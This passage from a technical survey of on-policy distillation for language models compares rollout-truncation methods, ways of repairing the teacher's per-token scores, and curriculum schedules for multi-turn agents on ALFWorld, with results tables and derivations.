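The method in the last row of the table starts with short rollouts and lengthens them as training proceeds. The reasoning is that the student and teacher differ most at the start, when late prefixes are most likely to be unfamiliar to the teacher. By the time the student writes longer rollouts, its text should be closer to the teacher's. Training with the growing limit took about as long as training with a fixed limit of 3,840 tokens, so the growing limit probably stayed well below 15,360 for most of the training. The method's good result therefore doesn't show that adding the full length later is useful.

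ADWIN, Liang and colleagues' method, adjusts the cut-off during training. The student generates text up to the current cut-off, between 64 and 2,048 tokens, and trains on it immediately. Meanwhile, the software continues a small sample of the unfinished rollouts in the background, up to 8,192 tokens. When these are complete, it computes the updates that the full rollouts and each possible cut-off would produce. It chooses the shortest cut-off whose update points in a similar enough direction to the full one.

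Liang and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between the two updates. One update can be split into a part that lies along the other and a part at right angles to it. The ratio of their squared lengths is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is at least 1 when $\rho \ge 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. ADWIN uses this value as its threshold. The comparison works better on a whole batch than on single rollouts, because many of the differences between short and full updates cancel out when the software averages them.

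With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, ADWIN reached an average of 40.3% on six mathematics and coding tests, compared with 37.2% for full rollouts, and needed about a quarter of the computation. With Qwen3-4B and specialist teachers, the averages were 60.9% and 59.3%. Liang and colleagues also trained the smaller student with fixed cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Average accuracy |
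|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 32.8% |
| 256 | 35.4% |
| 512 | 39.3% |
| 1,024 | 40.1% |
| 2,048 | 38.3% |
| Chosen by ADWIN | 40.3% |
| Full rollouts | 37.2% |

A fixed cut-off of 1,024 tokens did almost as well as ADWIN, so ADWIN's main benefit may be that developers don't have to search for the right value. A cut-off of 128 tokens did much worse than full rollouts, which conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' success with 100. Their test problems were easier and needed only about 1,000 tokens, so 100 tokens covered a larger part of each solution.

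ADWIN's advantage over full rollouts is a little puzzling. It chooses a cut-off where the update resembles the one from full rollouts, but an identical update would perform no better than full training. So the improvement must come from differences between the updates or from chance. An angle of 45 degrees between them allows substantial differences.

Other methods use the agreement between the two models to decide where to stop. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Prune-OPD, which tracks how much the models' most likely tokens overlap. It gives less weight to later text that it flags as unreliable and adjusts the length of subsequent rollouts. The paper also describes KAT, which stops a rollout when the two models have agreed closely for several stretches in a row, presumably because close agreement can signal a loop.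 The two methods react to opposite signals, and a method that checks only for incoherent text will miss repetition, and vice versa.

### Why late tokens improve without training

After Zhou and colleagues trained a student on only the first 100 tokens, its KL divergence from the teacher also fell by 30% to 40% at later positions. They suggest that the opening of a solution frames the problem and sets the strategy, so a student that learns to start like the teacher also continues more like it.

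The paper's own example fits this poorly. The problem gives the altitude of an isosceles right triangle and asks for the triangle's area. In the first 100 tokens, the solution states that the altitude is half the length of a leg, which is false. The last 100 tokens derive the correct relationship and reach the right answer, 32, so the mistake in the opening did not determine the outcome.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested the idea more directly. For each AIME 2024 problem, they had the teacher write 256 openings and let the untrained student continue from them. This helped only modestly, and much less than training the student on rollouts of the same length, which suggests that a good opening is not all that matters. When they repeated the test with a student trained on the first tenth of the rollout length, it did equally well with and without the teacher's opening.

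Training on early tokens evidently changes how the student writes the rest of the solution, most likely because the same weights produce both parts. A habit such as setting up an equation before calculating can appear in the first few hundred tokens and be useful in the next few thousand. But when Zhang, Chai and colleagues trained JustRL-1.5B on early tokens alone, with the weaker R1-Distill model as the teacher, the student's performance fell toward the teacher's level.

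The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the effect. Training made the student's answers much shorter, so fewer rollouts reached the later positions, and those that did may have differed from the rollouts before training in ways that affect the KL. A lower KL also does not mean the text is more often correct.

### When late supervision helps

Training on only the early part of an output cannot teach a behavior that appears later. Zhang, Chai and colleagues demonstrated this with a small student transformer that had to steer a point around an obstacle to a target in up to 50 steps. Training on full runs, or on runs that gradually grew longer, gave a success rate of 100%. Training on the first 25% of each run gave 93%, but training on the first 20% gave 0%, because the student learned which way to set off but not how to get around the obstacle. Liang and colleagues caution that ADWIN may work poorly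 on tasks whose decisive signals come near the end, such as completing a proof or making a program run.

Some evidence from language models also favors full rollouts. When Zhou and colleagues trained all of the Qwen student's weights instead of using LoRA, full rollouts reached 58.20% on MATH-500 and the 100-token cut-off reached 56.20%. The difference is only 40 attempts out of 2,000, but the cut-off had led by 3.5 points when the same two models were used with LoRA. In the same test with a Gemma student and teacher, the cut-off reached 26.65%, while full rollouts reached 13.90%, barely above the student's 13.45% before training.

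Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for late supervision. In their method, the student writes one answer to each problem before training begins, and the teacher scores these answers once. Training then reuses the stored answers but recalculates the student's probabilities at each step, so the per-token rewards change as the student learns.

They used these stored rollouts to compare training on the first quarter, first half, first three quarters and all of each answer. They gave the shorter versions more answers per problem so that every run trained on the same total number of tokens. Training on complete answers gave the best peak accuracy, and training on only the first quarter led to slower learning and a clearly worse final result. The student must therefore have learned something from late tokens that it could not have learned from more early tokens.

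This seems to contradict the experiments in which late tokens were useless or harmful, but the teacher was scoring different text. Stored rollouts come from the student before this training, when in most of these experiments it could already write reasonable, complete answers. Fresh rollouts come from the student as it changes during training, and they can become longer and more repetitive. A teacher's late scores may be useful on stored rollouts but misleading on fresh ones. The method did worse than ordinary on-policy distillation when the student was a base model whose initial answers were poor, which is consistent with this explanation.

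Zhao and colleagues' wider comparison of stored and fresh rollouts also supports this. Stored rollouts gave better results over the course of training for 14 of the 17 student-teacher pairs tested. Their advantage tended to be larger when the student and teacher overlapped less (the correlation between overlap and advantage was −0.73). With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as its teacher, Qwen3-1.7B ended 9.5 percentage points higher with stored rollouts than with fresh ones, although both methods had the same limit of about 4,000 tokens.

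Zhao and colleagues then continued training the students from stored rollouts on fresh ones. Accuracy fell for pairs with low overlap, to the level of students trained on fresh rollouts from the start, but improved for a pair with high overlap. This is good evidence for a self-reinforcing loop across training steps, which stored rollouts break because their text cannot change.

They also report that stored rollouts contain a larger share of tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student. They take this as a sign of closeness to the teacher, but part of the difference could arise just because the student has changed. Training may lower the student's probabilities for tokens that its earlier version chose, which raises those tokens' rewards even though the teacher's probabilities stay the same.

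### Stopping at random

A cut-off saves computation but changes the objective, because tokens beyond it never count. The method of Zhang, Tang and colleagues avoids this by stopping each rollout at a random point and giving the late tokens that remain more weight. The software divides the maximum length $L$ into blocks of $K$ tokens, draws a stopping point at random, and lets the student continue to the end of that block unless it finishes first. Given that the full rollout would be long enough, it includes the token at position $t$ with probability

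$$p_t = \frac{L - K\lfloor (t-1)/K \rfloor}{L},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The software multiplies that token's contribution to the update by $1/p_t$. A token that appears half the time thus counts double, and its average contribution is the same as in full training.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and blocks of 1,000, the token at position 8,500 has a weight of 2, and a token in the last block has a weight of 16. Without blocks, the last token would have a weight of 16,000, and a single rollout could dominate the update. The weights still add noise, though Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that larger batches reduced this noise. The correction also depends on token-level training, because a sequence-level reward for an early token would need the scores the missing text would have received.

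For a rollout of full length $T$ and a length limit of $L$, the method skips on average about $T/(2L)$ of the tokens, which is 25% if the rollout would reach half the limit and 50% if it would reach the limit. In experiments with student models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, the method generated 25% to 48% fewer tokens and trained 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, with accuracy close to that of full rollouts.

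These savings are smaller than those from an early cut-off, but they do not depend on late scores being useless. On average, this method makes nearly the same update as full training, so it keeps any benefit or harm from late scores.

### Bad late scores, influential early tokens or cheaper training

Three explanations could explain why early cut-offs work, and they lead to different advice. If late scores are unreliable, a developer should avoid or correct them even when computation is unlimited. If late scores are reliable but the model learns more from early tokens, training on late tokens does no harm but is a poor use of limited computation. If the main benefit is that training takes less computation, a developer who has enough of it has no reason to cut rollouts short.

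The evidence that late scores are unreliable comes mostly from the runs that collapsed and the late segments that left a student worse than before, which suggest that these scores can be harmful as well as wasteful. But the same student and teacher trained without collapse at 15,360 tokens in another study, and late tokens from stored rollouts helped. Late scores therefore seem to become harmful under particular conditions, especially when the two models differ greatly and training has already degraded the student's text. None of these experiments trained a student on late tokens that followed prefixes known to be sound, which would show whether late position alone does harm.

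Training on only the first 30% of tokens can match training on the whole rollout, even when full training works well, because of the influence of early tokens. An early decision can determine whether a solution succeeds, and training on early text can teach habits that the student also uses later. The test with teacher-written openings suggests that the habits matter more, at least for the R1-Distill student. This also helps explain why giving the first 30% of tokens more weight, while still training on the rest, added only 0.4 points in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, because full training already includes the early tokens and teaches the same habits.

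Reduced computation is the best-supported benefit of cutting rollouts off early. It appears in every comparison with full rollouts that reports computation, including those where accuracy hardly changed. It could also improve accuracy indirectly, because a developer can use the saved time for a wider range of problems. Zhou and colleagues think this might make short rollouts the better choice under a fixed budget. But they also think full rollouts would very likely work better for models with around a trillion parameters and millions of training rollouts, although they ran no experiments at that scale.

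## Training experiments: repairing the signal instead of cutting it

Cutting rollouts short avoids bad late scores but also gives up any good ones. Other methods keep more of the later text and try to make its scores more useful. Some change the weight of each score or how the software computes it, and others change the student's text or the teacher. Each method is based on an assumption about what makes the scores poor. Its results test that assumption only loosely, because a method can help for reasons its designers did not intend.

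### Weighting tokens by accumulated disagreement

Importance weighting by prefix assumes that scores become less useful as the student's text moves away from what the teacher would write. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* starts from the observation that reverse KL fell by only about 20% before the student stopped improving, so training seems to move the student only a short distance. Within such a limit, the best reachable distribution $q$ over whole outputs solves

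$$\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted distance from the current student. Let $\lambda$ be the price of moving away from the student. Adding the priced constraint to the objective and setting the derivative to zero shows that $\log q(y)$ is, up to a constant, a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. The teacher's has weight $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and the student's has weight $1-\alpha$. The solution is therefore

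$$q^*(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{Z}\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An $\alpha$ near 0 leaves the student almost unchanged, and an $\alpha$ of 1 turns it into the teacher. If the student gives two possible outputs 0.6 and 0.4 and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7, $\alpha = 0.5$ leads to 0.445 and 0.555.

The optimum therefore weights the student's outputs by a power of the probability ratio. The researchers apply the same idea to prefixes. They weight the token at position $t$ by

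$$\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha} = \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{k<t} r_k\Big),$$

divided by the average of this quantity at that position.

This raw weight is unstable because it multiplies one ratio for every earlier token. If the average per-token reward is −0.05, the product after 1,000 tokens is typically $e^{-50}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight's average over everything the student could write is exactly 1, so nearly all of that average comes from prefixes the student almost never produces. In a real batch, one or two rollouts can get almost all the weight. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the weights more even, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ the typical weight becomes 0.61. In training, $\alpha$ values of 1 and 0.1 did substantial damage, while 0.01 and 0.001 roughly matched unweighted distillation.

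Dividing by the average at each position also means that the mean weight is 1 at every depth. The derivation thus favors some rollouts over others at the same depth, but it does not favor early tokens over late ones on average, contrary to how the paper interprets it. That preference comes from the practical weight that the researchers use instead:

$$w_t = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|r_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|r_k|}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

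Here the disagreements are added instead of multiplied. The absolute values stop positive rewards from canceling negative ones, and dividing by the rollout's total keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The weight falls from 1.5 at the first token to 1 at the last, so early tokens get extra weight without reducing the ordinary weight of late ones. The weights depend on where the disagreement occurs, not on its total size, so a rollout that barely departs from the teacher gets the same range of weights as one that departs badly.

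| Weighting | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 43.3% |
| Raw ratio weight | 42.1% |
| Steady decline with position | 44.1% |
| Hand-designed schedule by position | 44.8% |
| Accumulated disagreement, positive and negative rewards cancel | 45.9% |
| Accumulated disagreement, absolute values | 48.9% |

Weights that follow the disagreement in each rollout did much better than weights that depend only on position. This is some of the better evidence that drift matters more than length. The paper attributes these scores to a Qwen3-0.6B student, but elsewhere it reports that student staying below 20% on the same test, so the scores probably come from the 4-billion-parameter student early in training. That student's lead over ordinary distillation on AIME 2025 shrank from 6.9 points at step 10 to 1.7 points at the end. Across all student-teacher pairs, the final gains averaged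 between 0.9 and 1.9 points. Weighting needs no extra teacher computation, but it seems to mainly speed up learning.

A developer can also select rollouts by whether their answers are right. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) use a checker to score each rollout. If the score is above the average for that problem, they keep the rollout only if the teacher gives it a higher total probability than the student does. They keep any other rollout only if the teacher gives it a lower total probability. With a Qwen2.5-1.5B student, this raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 46.9% when test answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, and from 50.9% to 53.7% when the limit was about 8,000.

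The total reward of a long rollout is nearly always negative, so this gate probably discards most above-average rollouts and keeps most of the others. That would fit with what *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found, that the teacher's updates point toward success more often on incorrect rollouts. It also suggests that ordinary distillation does some of its harm by pulling the student away from correct solutions that the teacher would not have written, which can happen at any depth in the rollout.

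### Comparing more tokens at each position

Fu and colleagues locate the trouble in the sampled-token score, which judges a whole prediction by one token. In their local support matching, the software takes the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at a prefix, a set called $S$, and rescales both models' probabilities so that each adds up to 1 within $S$. The loss is the reverse KL between the rescaled distributions:

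$$\sum_{v\in S}\hat\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(v)}{\hat\pi_T(v)}.$$

The rescaling is essential because the loss ignores unlisted tokens. Without it, the loss would be lowest when the student gave each listed token only $1/e$, or 37%, of the teacher's probability and put the rest on unlisted tokens. In Fu and colleagues' test, training without rescaling quickly collapsed.

But rescaling can hide the probability that the student puts on unlisted tokens. Suppose the teacher gives two listed tokens 0.6 and 0.3, while the student gives them 0.02 and 0.01 and puts 0.97 on an unlisted token. After rescaling, both models give the listed tokens two thirds and one third, so the loss is zero. Fu and colleagues therefore also use top-p sampling, which stops the student from drawing its least likely tokens and so keeps rollouts closer to ordinary text. Matching without top-p sampling lowered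 accuracy on AIME 2024 from 20.4% to 17.7%. With top-p sampling, matching reached 23.6% and sampled-token scoring reached 21.6%.

Much of the headline gain comes from removing the unfair penalties that arise when the two models split the same marker into different tokens. Fu and colleagues did this by leaving the problematic special tokens out of the update, which they call masking. These are averages over five mathematics tests for a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student:

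| Training | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token scoring | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Local support matching | 41.7% | 41.5% |

Masking alone accounts for 4.3 of the 5.3 points. The remaining 1.0 point is weak evidence, because each model had one attempt per problem and one AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points. Even the gain from masking depends heavily on five more correct answers on AIME 2024.

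Local support matching did better when training alternated between mathematics and a household-task game. It raised the mathematics average from 34.8% to 41.7%, while masking reached only 36.6%. But in the same setting, two variants that chose the token list differently scored 28.4% and 26.9%, about the same as the untrained student. Liu and colleagues found a top-k comparison slightly worse than sampled-token scoring for both of their students. Comparing several tokens is less noisy than judging by one, but it also passes on the teacher's probabilities more exactly, and these can favor repeated text. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve this problem.

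### Looking one token ahead

Liu and colleagues try to keep the teacher's later scores informative by rewarding tokens that leave the teacher confident about what comes next. Their lookahead reward takes the student's eight most likely tokens at a position and tries each one. For each candidate $v$, it records $c(v)$, the highest probability that the teacher then gives to any next token. The candidate's bonus is

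$$b(v) = \frac{c(v)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c$ over the eight candidates. The reward for the sampled token becomes $r_t + \gamma\, b(y_t)$, with $\gamma = 1$ in the main runs. The paper prints the bonus as an addition to a cost, which would discourage confidence, but the teacher's confidence rose during training, so the code evidently rewards it.

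Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the differences in confidence. With three candidates, confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give bonuses of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Confidences of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60 give almost exactly the same bonuses, so a trivial difference can count as much as a large one.

To limit computation, the software computes the bonus only where the student is uncertain, which was about 15% to 25% of positions early in training and 10% later. At 10%, the candidates add about 0.8 teacher evaluations for every token in the rollout. An attention mask, which controls what text each token can use, lets the teacher evaluate many candidates together without mixing them up.

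The lookahead reward raised the average on six mathematics and coding tests from 45.78% to 48.35% for a 7-billion-parameter student, a gain of 2.57 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter student gained 1.61 points. The smaller student's results at different rollout limits, averaged over three years of AIME problems, fit the idea that the bonus protects late scores:

| Limit on rollout length | Ordinary distillation | With lookahead reward |
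|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 | 35.1% | 39.3% |

The advantage at 39,000 tokens exists mostly because ordinary distillation declines. It is also a little uncertain, because two of the three scores behind the 39.3% (36.75% and 34.92%) cannot result from eight attempts at each of 30 problems. These two scores may contain small errors or come from a different number of attempts.

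The reward can favor confident repetition. When Liu and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 10, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 37.1%, and the student wrote repetitive text that inflated the teacher's confidence. The ordinary per-token reward is close to zero inside a loop, so nothing offsets the bonus. The uncertainty trigger gives some protection, because a student already in a loop is usually certain and gets no bonus. But the student may well be uncertain at points where it could enter or leave a loop, and the bonus at those points favors entering the loop or staying in it.

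Liu and colleagues argue that high confidence means a prefix is close to text the teacher handles well, but their proof shows only that a prefix close to such text cannot lower the teacher's confidence much. A large drop in confidence therefore indicates an unfamiliar prefix, though confidence can also stay high on an unfamiliar prefix, as it does in loops. Liu and colleagues also treat high confidence and low entropy as nearly equivalent, yet in their ablation, rewarding low entropy gave 25.8% on AIME 2026, compared with 34.2% for rewarding high confidence and 32.1% for no bonus. If the bonus worked simply by making the teacher more certain, the two bonuses should have performed much more alike.

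### Letting the teacher write part of the rollout

If the student's mistakes make later scores unreliable, the teacher can step in and write part of the text. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, measure the cost of such teacher intervention as off-policy load:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is again the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the student's, $N$ is the length of the rollout and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions the teacher wrote. If the teacher writes 100 of 1,000 tokens and the log-probability gap on them averages 1, the load is 0.1. The load is high when the teacher writes a lot or when it writes text that the student would be unlikely to produce.

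Rollout accuracy and off-policy load both rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text the teacher generated. The first teacher tokens therefore improved accuracy the most, but also moved the rollouts furthest from the student's own text.

Better rollouts did not always produce a better student. With rollouts limited to 515 tokens, a Qwen3-0.6B student peaked at 67.0% accuracy without teacher intervention, 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, and 64.5% when it wrote 31.5%. Later in training, however, the share of peak accuracy retained by the student with the most intervention was about 2.25 times that of the student with none. The short limit makes this weak evidence about long rollouts, but it shows that the amount of intervention that gives the highest peak can differ from the amount that gives the most stable training.

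MAESTRO, a method from Wang, Ren and colleagues, compares the two models' most likely tokens after every paragraph. If the models disagree enough, the teacher writes the next paragraph, or several if the disagreement is large. The software allows at most two interventions and ends the rollout after the last one. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16% to 5% during training as the models became more similar. Disagreement does not always mean an error, so the teacher may also interrupt a sound approach that it would not have chosen.

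With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 41.2% for ordinary distillation, 43.4% for a truncation method and 47.1% for MAESTRO. Relay-OPD, an earlier method in which the teacher takes over for a fixed number of paragraphs, reached 45.2%. MAESTRO's training rollouts were 67.3% shorter than those of ordinary distillation, so some of its gain could come from cutting the text. In a separate test, letting the student continue for 1,000 to 4,000 tokens after the last intervention did not beat stopping immediately. However, the truncation method gained only 2.2 points, compared with MAESTRO's 5.9, which suggests that the intervention itself also helped.

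### Critique and rewriting

Critique-guided distillation uses the teacher's ability to recognize errors that it would otherwise continue. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher receives each incorrect rollout with the reference answer and writes a critique listing the mistakes. The method keeps the student's text through the paragraph containing the last listed mistake and adds the critique, and the student writes a new ending. The teacher scores this ending with the critique still in its context. The student trains only on the new ending, with the critique removed from its context, so it has to learn to make the correction without being told about the error. Correct rollouts go through ordinary distillation.

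The researchers tested the effect on 161 incorrect rollouts. Three quarters of the way through the text after the cut, the teacher's recoverability was 0.14 on the original rollouts and 0.67 on the rewritten ones. This comparison favors the method because the teacher could see the critique, which ends with the correct answer. The student continued without the critique, and its recoverability rose from 0.03 to 0.16, which is better evidence that the text itself had improved.

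Critique-guided distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on six mathematics tests from 50.08% to 54.65%. Two simpler versions of the method help explain the gain. One replaced the critique with a generic instruction to check and redo the reasoning, but still used the teacher's critique to choose where the rewrite began. The other showed the critique to the student during rewriting but hid it from the teacher during scoring.

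| Training method | Answers up to about 16,000 tokens | Up to about 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 49.99% | 50.08% |
| Generic instruction | 50.86% | 52.87% |
| Critique hidden from the teacher during scoring | 50.62% | 52.26% |
| Full method | 50.32% | 54.65% |

At the longer limit, the generic instruction produced about 60% of the full gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting the student try again from a well-chosen point. Hiding the critique from the teacher during scoring lowered the student's performance by 2.4 points, which suggests that better-informed scores also help. In a single-seed test, giving the reference answer without a critique left the student at 48.67%, below ordinary distillation, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them.

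Almost all of the gain disappears at the shorter limit. The critique-trained student wrote 10,200 tokens per answer on average, compared with 5,300 after ordinary distillation, and it did worse than the ordinary student when answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Some of the extra length seems to go into repairing mistakes. When both students continued from incorrect prefixes, the critique-trained one succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, but they did equally well from correct prefixes.

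The method needs reference answers and a second round of generation for each incorrect rollout. By steps 31 to 40, a training step took about 870 seconds, compared with 560 for ordinary distillation. The method still used only 42% as much total computation as ordinary distillation, because the student reached its best validation score at step 40 instead of step 80.

### Reliable scores or familiar text

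A teacher scores text most reliably when it resembles the teacher's own, but a student gains little from practicing on text it will never write. The critique-guided distillation paper measured how much the training text of several methods differs from what the student writes in use. One measure compares token positions. The other uses a classifier trained on the student's internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of text. Both measures range from 0 (no detectable difference) to 1 (complete difference).

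| Method | Difference in position | Difference in activations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50.08% |
| Critique and rewriting | 0.16 | 0.05 | 54.65% |
| Cutting rollouts at 8,192 tokens | 0.21 | 0.09 | 52.55% |
| Teacher takes over briefly (Relay-OPD) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 53.68% |
| Teacher replaces unlikely tokens | 0.15 | 0.15 | 46.08% |
| Teacher rewrites whole solutions | 0.53 | 0.50 | 41.42% |

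Ordinary distillation matches the student's own text most closely but does not give the best result. Rewriting whole solutions is worst on both measures. Critique-guided distillation gets a good match because the student writes every token it trains on. The last two methods also use a different loss, so the mismatch may not be the only reason they did badly.

The benefit of changing the training text also varies between models. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 student, ordinary distillation averaged 54.7%, critique-guided distillation 57.2%, truncation 54.5% and Relay-OPD 50.4%. That comparison used one run per method. It also mostly reused training lengths chosen for the Qwen student, which could have disadvantaged some methods.

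### Training the teacher on the student's prefixes

Changing the teacher avoids part of this trade-off, because the student can keep training on its own complete rollouts. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut student rollouts at random points between 1% and 90% of their length and had the teacher continue them. A checker rewarded correct final answers, and reinforcement learning updated the teacher only on the tokens it wrote. The researchers then froze the teacher and used it for ordinary distillation.

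Adapting the teacher to student prefixes in this way greatly improved recoverability. In the table, the Qwen3-4B teacher continues text written by Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill teacher continues text written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series. Each number is an average over five mathematics tests.

| Measurement | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B, original | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
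|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no student text | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| Teacher, after 50% of a rollout | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| Teacher, after 90% of a rollout | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |
| Student after distillation | 31.5% | 35.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |

The adapted Qwen3-4B became worse at solving problems alone but produced a better student, so a teacher's accuracy when working alone does not fully predict its usefulness. The adapted teacher reached 47.7% when continuing from nearly finished student solutions, although the untrained student solved only 12.5% of the problems. The teacher must therefore often abandon the student's solution and start again. A final-answer reward encourages this but does not directly teach the teacher to score each of the student's tokens well, which may be why a 25-point improvement in recoverability raised the student's score by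 less than 4 points.

As a control, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave other copies of the teachers the same amount of reinforcement learning on problems without student prefixes. Students trained by these teachers scored 32.0% and 32.4%. Practice on student prefixes therefore accounts for most of the gain with Qwen3-4B, but for only 0.9 of the 3.0 points with the DeepSeek teacher. When JustRL-1.5B taught the same DeepSeek student, adaptation added just 0.8 points. None of these comparisons includes repeated training runs.

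Adaptation also takes a lot of compute. The teacher generated 40 continuations per problem over five passes through the data, while distillation used four student rollouts per problem. The prefixes also become outdated as the student learns. A second round with fresh prefixes raised the Qwen student from 35.3% to 36.6%, but both models had more training by then, so the fresh prefixes may not have caused the gain.

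### Results and costs

The table gives one main result for each remedy, but these results can't be used to rank the remedies because the models, tests and training settings differ. Even with the same student and teacher, Relay-OPD scored 40.1% on AIME 2024 in the critique study and 44.7% in the intervention study, a gap as large as several of the gains below.

| Remedy | Assumed cause of poor scores | Ordinary distillation | With remedy | Main cost |
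|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by accumulated disagreement | Drift from the teacher's text | 55.3% | 57.1% | Almost none |
| Reward gating | Teacher misjudges whole rollouts | 44.0% | 46.9% | A checker and several rollouts per problem |
| Local support matching | One token is a fragile basis for a score | 36.4% | 41.7% (masking alone: 40.7%) | Sensitive to rescaling, sampling and choice of tokens |
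| Lookahead reward | Some tokens leave the teacher less certain | 45.8% | 48.4% | Extra teacher evaluations, risk of repetition |
| Teacher intervention | Early errors spoil later text | 41.2% | 47.1% | Teacher must generate text, which may be unlike the student's |
| Critique and rewriting | Teacher continues errors it can recognize | 50.1% | 54.7% | Reference answers, rewrites and longer final answers |
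| Teacher adaptation | Teacher has no practice on student prefixes | 31.5% | 35.3% | Reinforcement learning for the teacher, possible loss of accuracy |

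## Training experiments with agents that act over many turns

A student solving a mathematics problem can abandon a wrong equation and start again. An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated house, an online shop or a code repository, where a wrong action has effects that last until another action reverses them. On each turn, the agent reads an observation and writes some reasoning and an action. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. With $g$ for the task, $o_t$ for the observation at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the agent's response, the teacher scores $r_t$ after the history

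$$h_t = (g, o_0, r_0, o_1, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The student's actions determine which observations the environment returns. *TurnOPD* (2026) points out that an early action therefore changes the later contexts in which the teacher has to give scores.

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, includes the task "heat some apple and put it in sidetable". A competent agent finds an apple, heats it in the microwave and carries it to the side table. The student might instead put the apple on the table cold and write that the task is done. The teacher would rarely produce this history. It may still give high probability to picking the apple up again, or it may continue as if the student's claim were true and favor a useless action.

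This mistake uses up a few turns out of a typical limit of 30. In WebShop, a simulated online store, buying the wrong product ends the episode. So the damage one wrong action can do, $u$ in the bound for DAgger, depends on the environment as well as on the teacher's ability to recover.

### Starting with early turns or final turns

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between student and teacher at each turn on ALFWorld and found that it rose with the turn number. When they trained four students with fewer than 2 billion parameters on full episodes, the KL rose during training, responses grew longer and success fell to nearly zero. Larger students learned, although their KL started at around 1,000 per episode and ended near 60.

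They attribute the rise to errors accumulating across turns, but do not establish whether the student failed to imitate the teacher or the teacher became uncertain. Late turns, like late tokens, probably come disproportionately from difficult tasks and failed attempts. Growing context is a less likely cause, because the prompts include only the two most recent turns, at least in evaluation.

Their method, TCOD, changes the order in which the student meets the turns. One version starts with early turns by ending each episode after $k$ turns and raising the limit during training:

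$$k = \min\big(1 + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor,\; 30\big),$$

where $n$ is the training step and $\eta$ the number of steps spent at each limit. With $\eta = 2$, the limit reaches 30 turns at step 58 of 250, so more than three quarters of training uses full-length episodes. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from a better start, since the method soon stops avoiding late turns.

The other version trains the student on the final turns first. The software replays most of a successful teacher episode to bring the environment close to the goal, and the student finishes the task. As training proceeds, the student takes over earlier, until it performs the whole task. This method requires successful teacher episodes.

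In *Dense Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The table shows success on ALFWorld. The test tasks differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Student | Teacher | Full episodes throughout | Early turns first | Final turns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
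| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 24.1% | 24.6% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | 36.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 42.6% | 31.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 42.8% | 51.7% | 43.5% |

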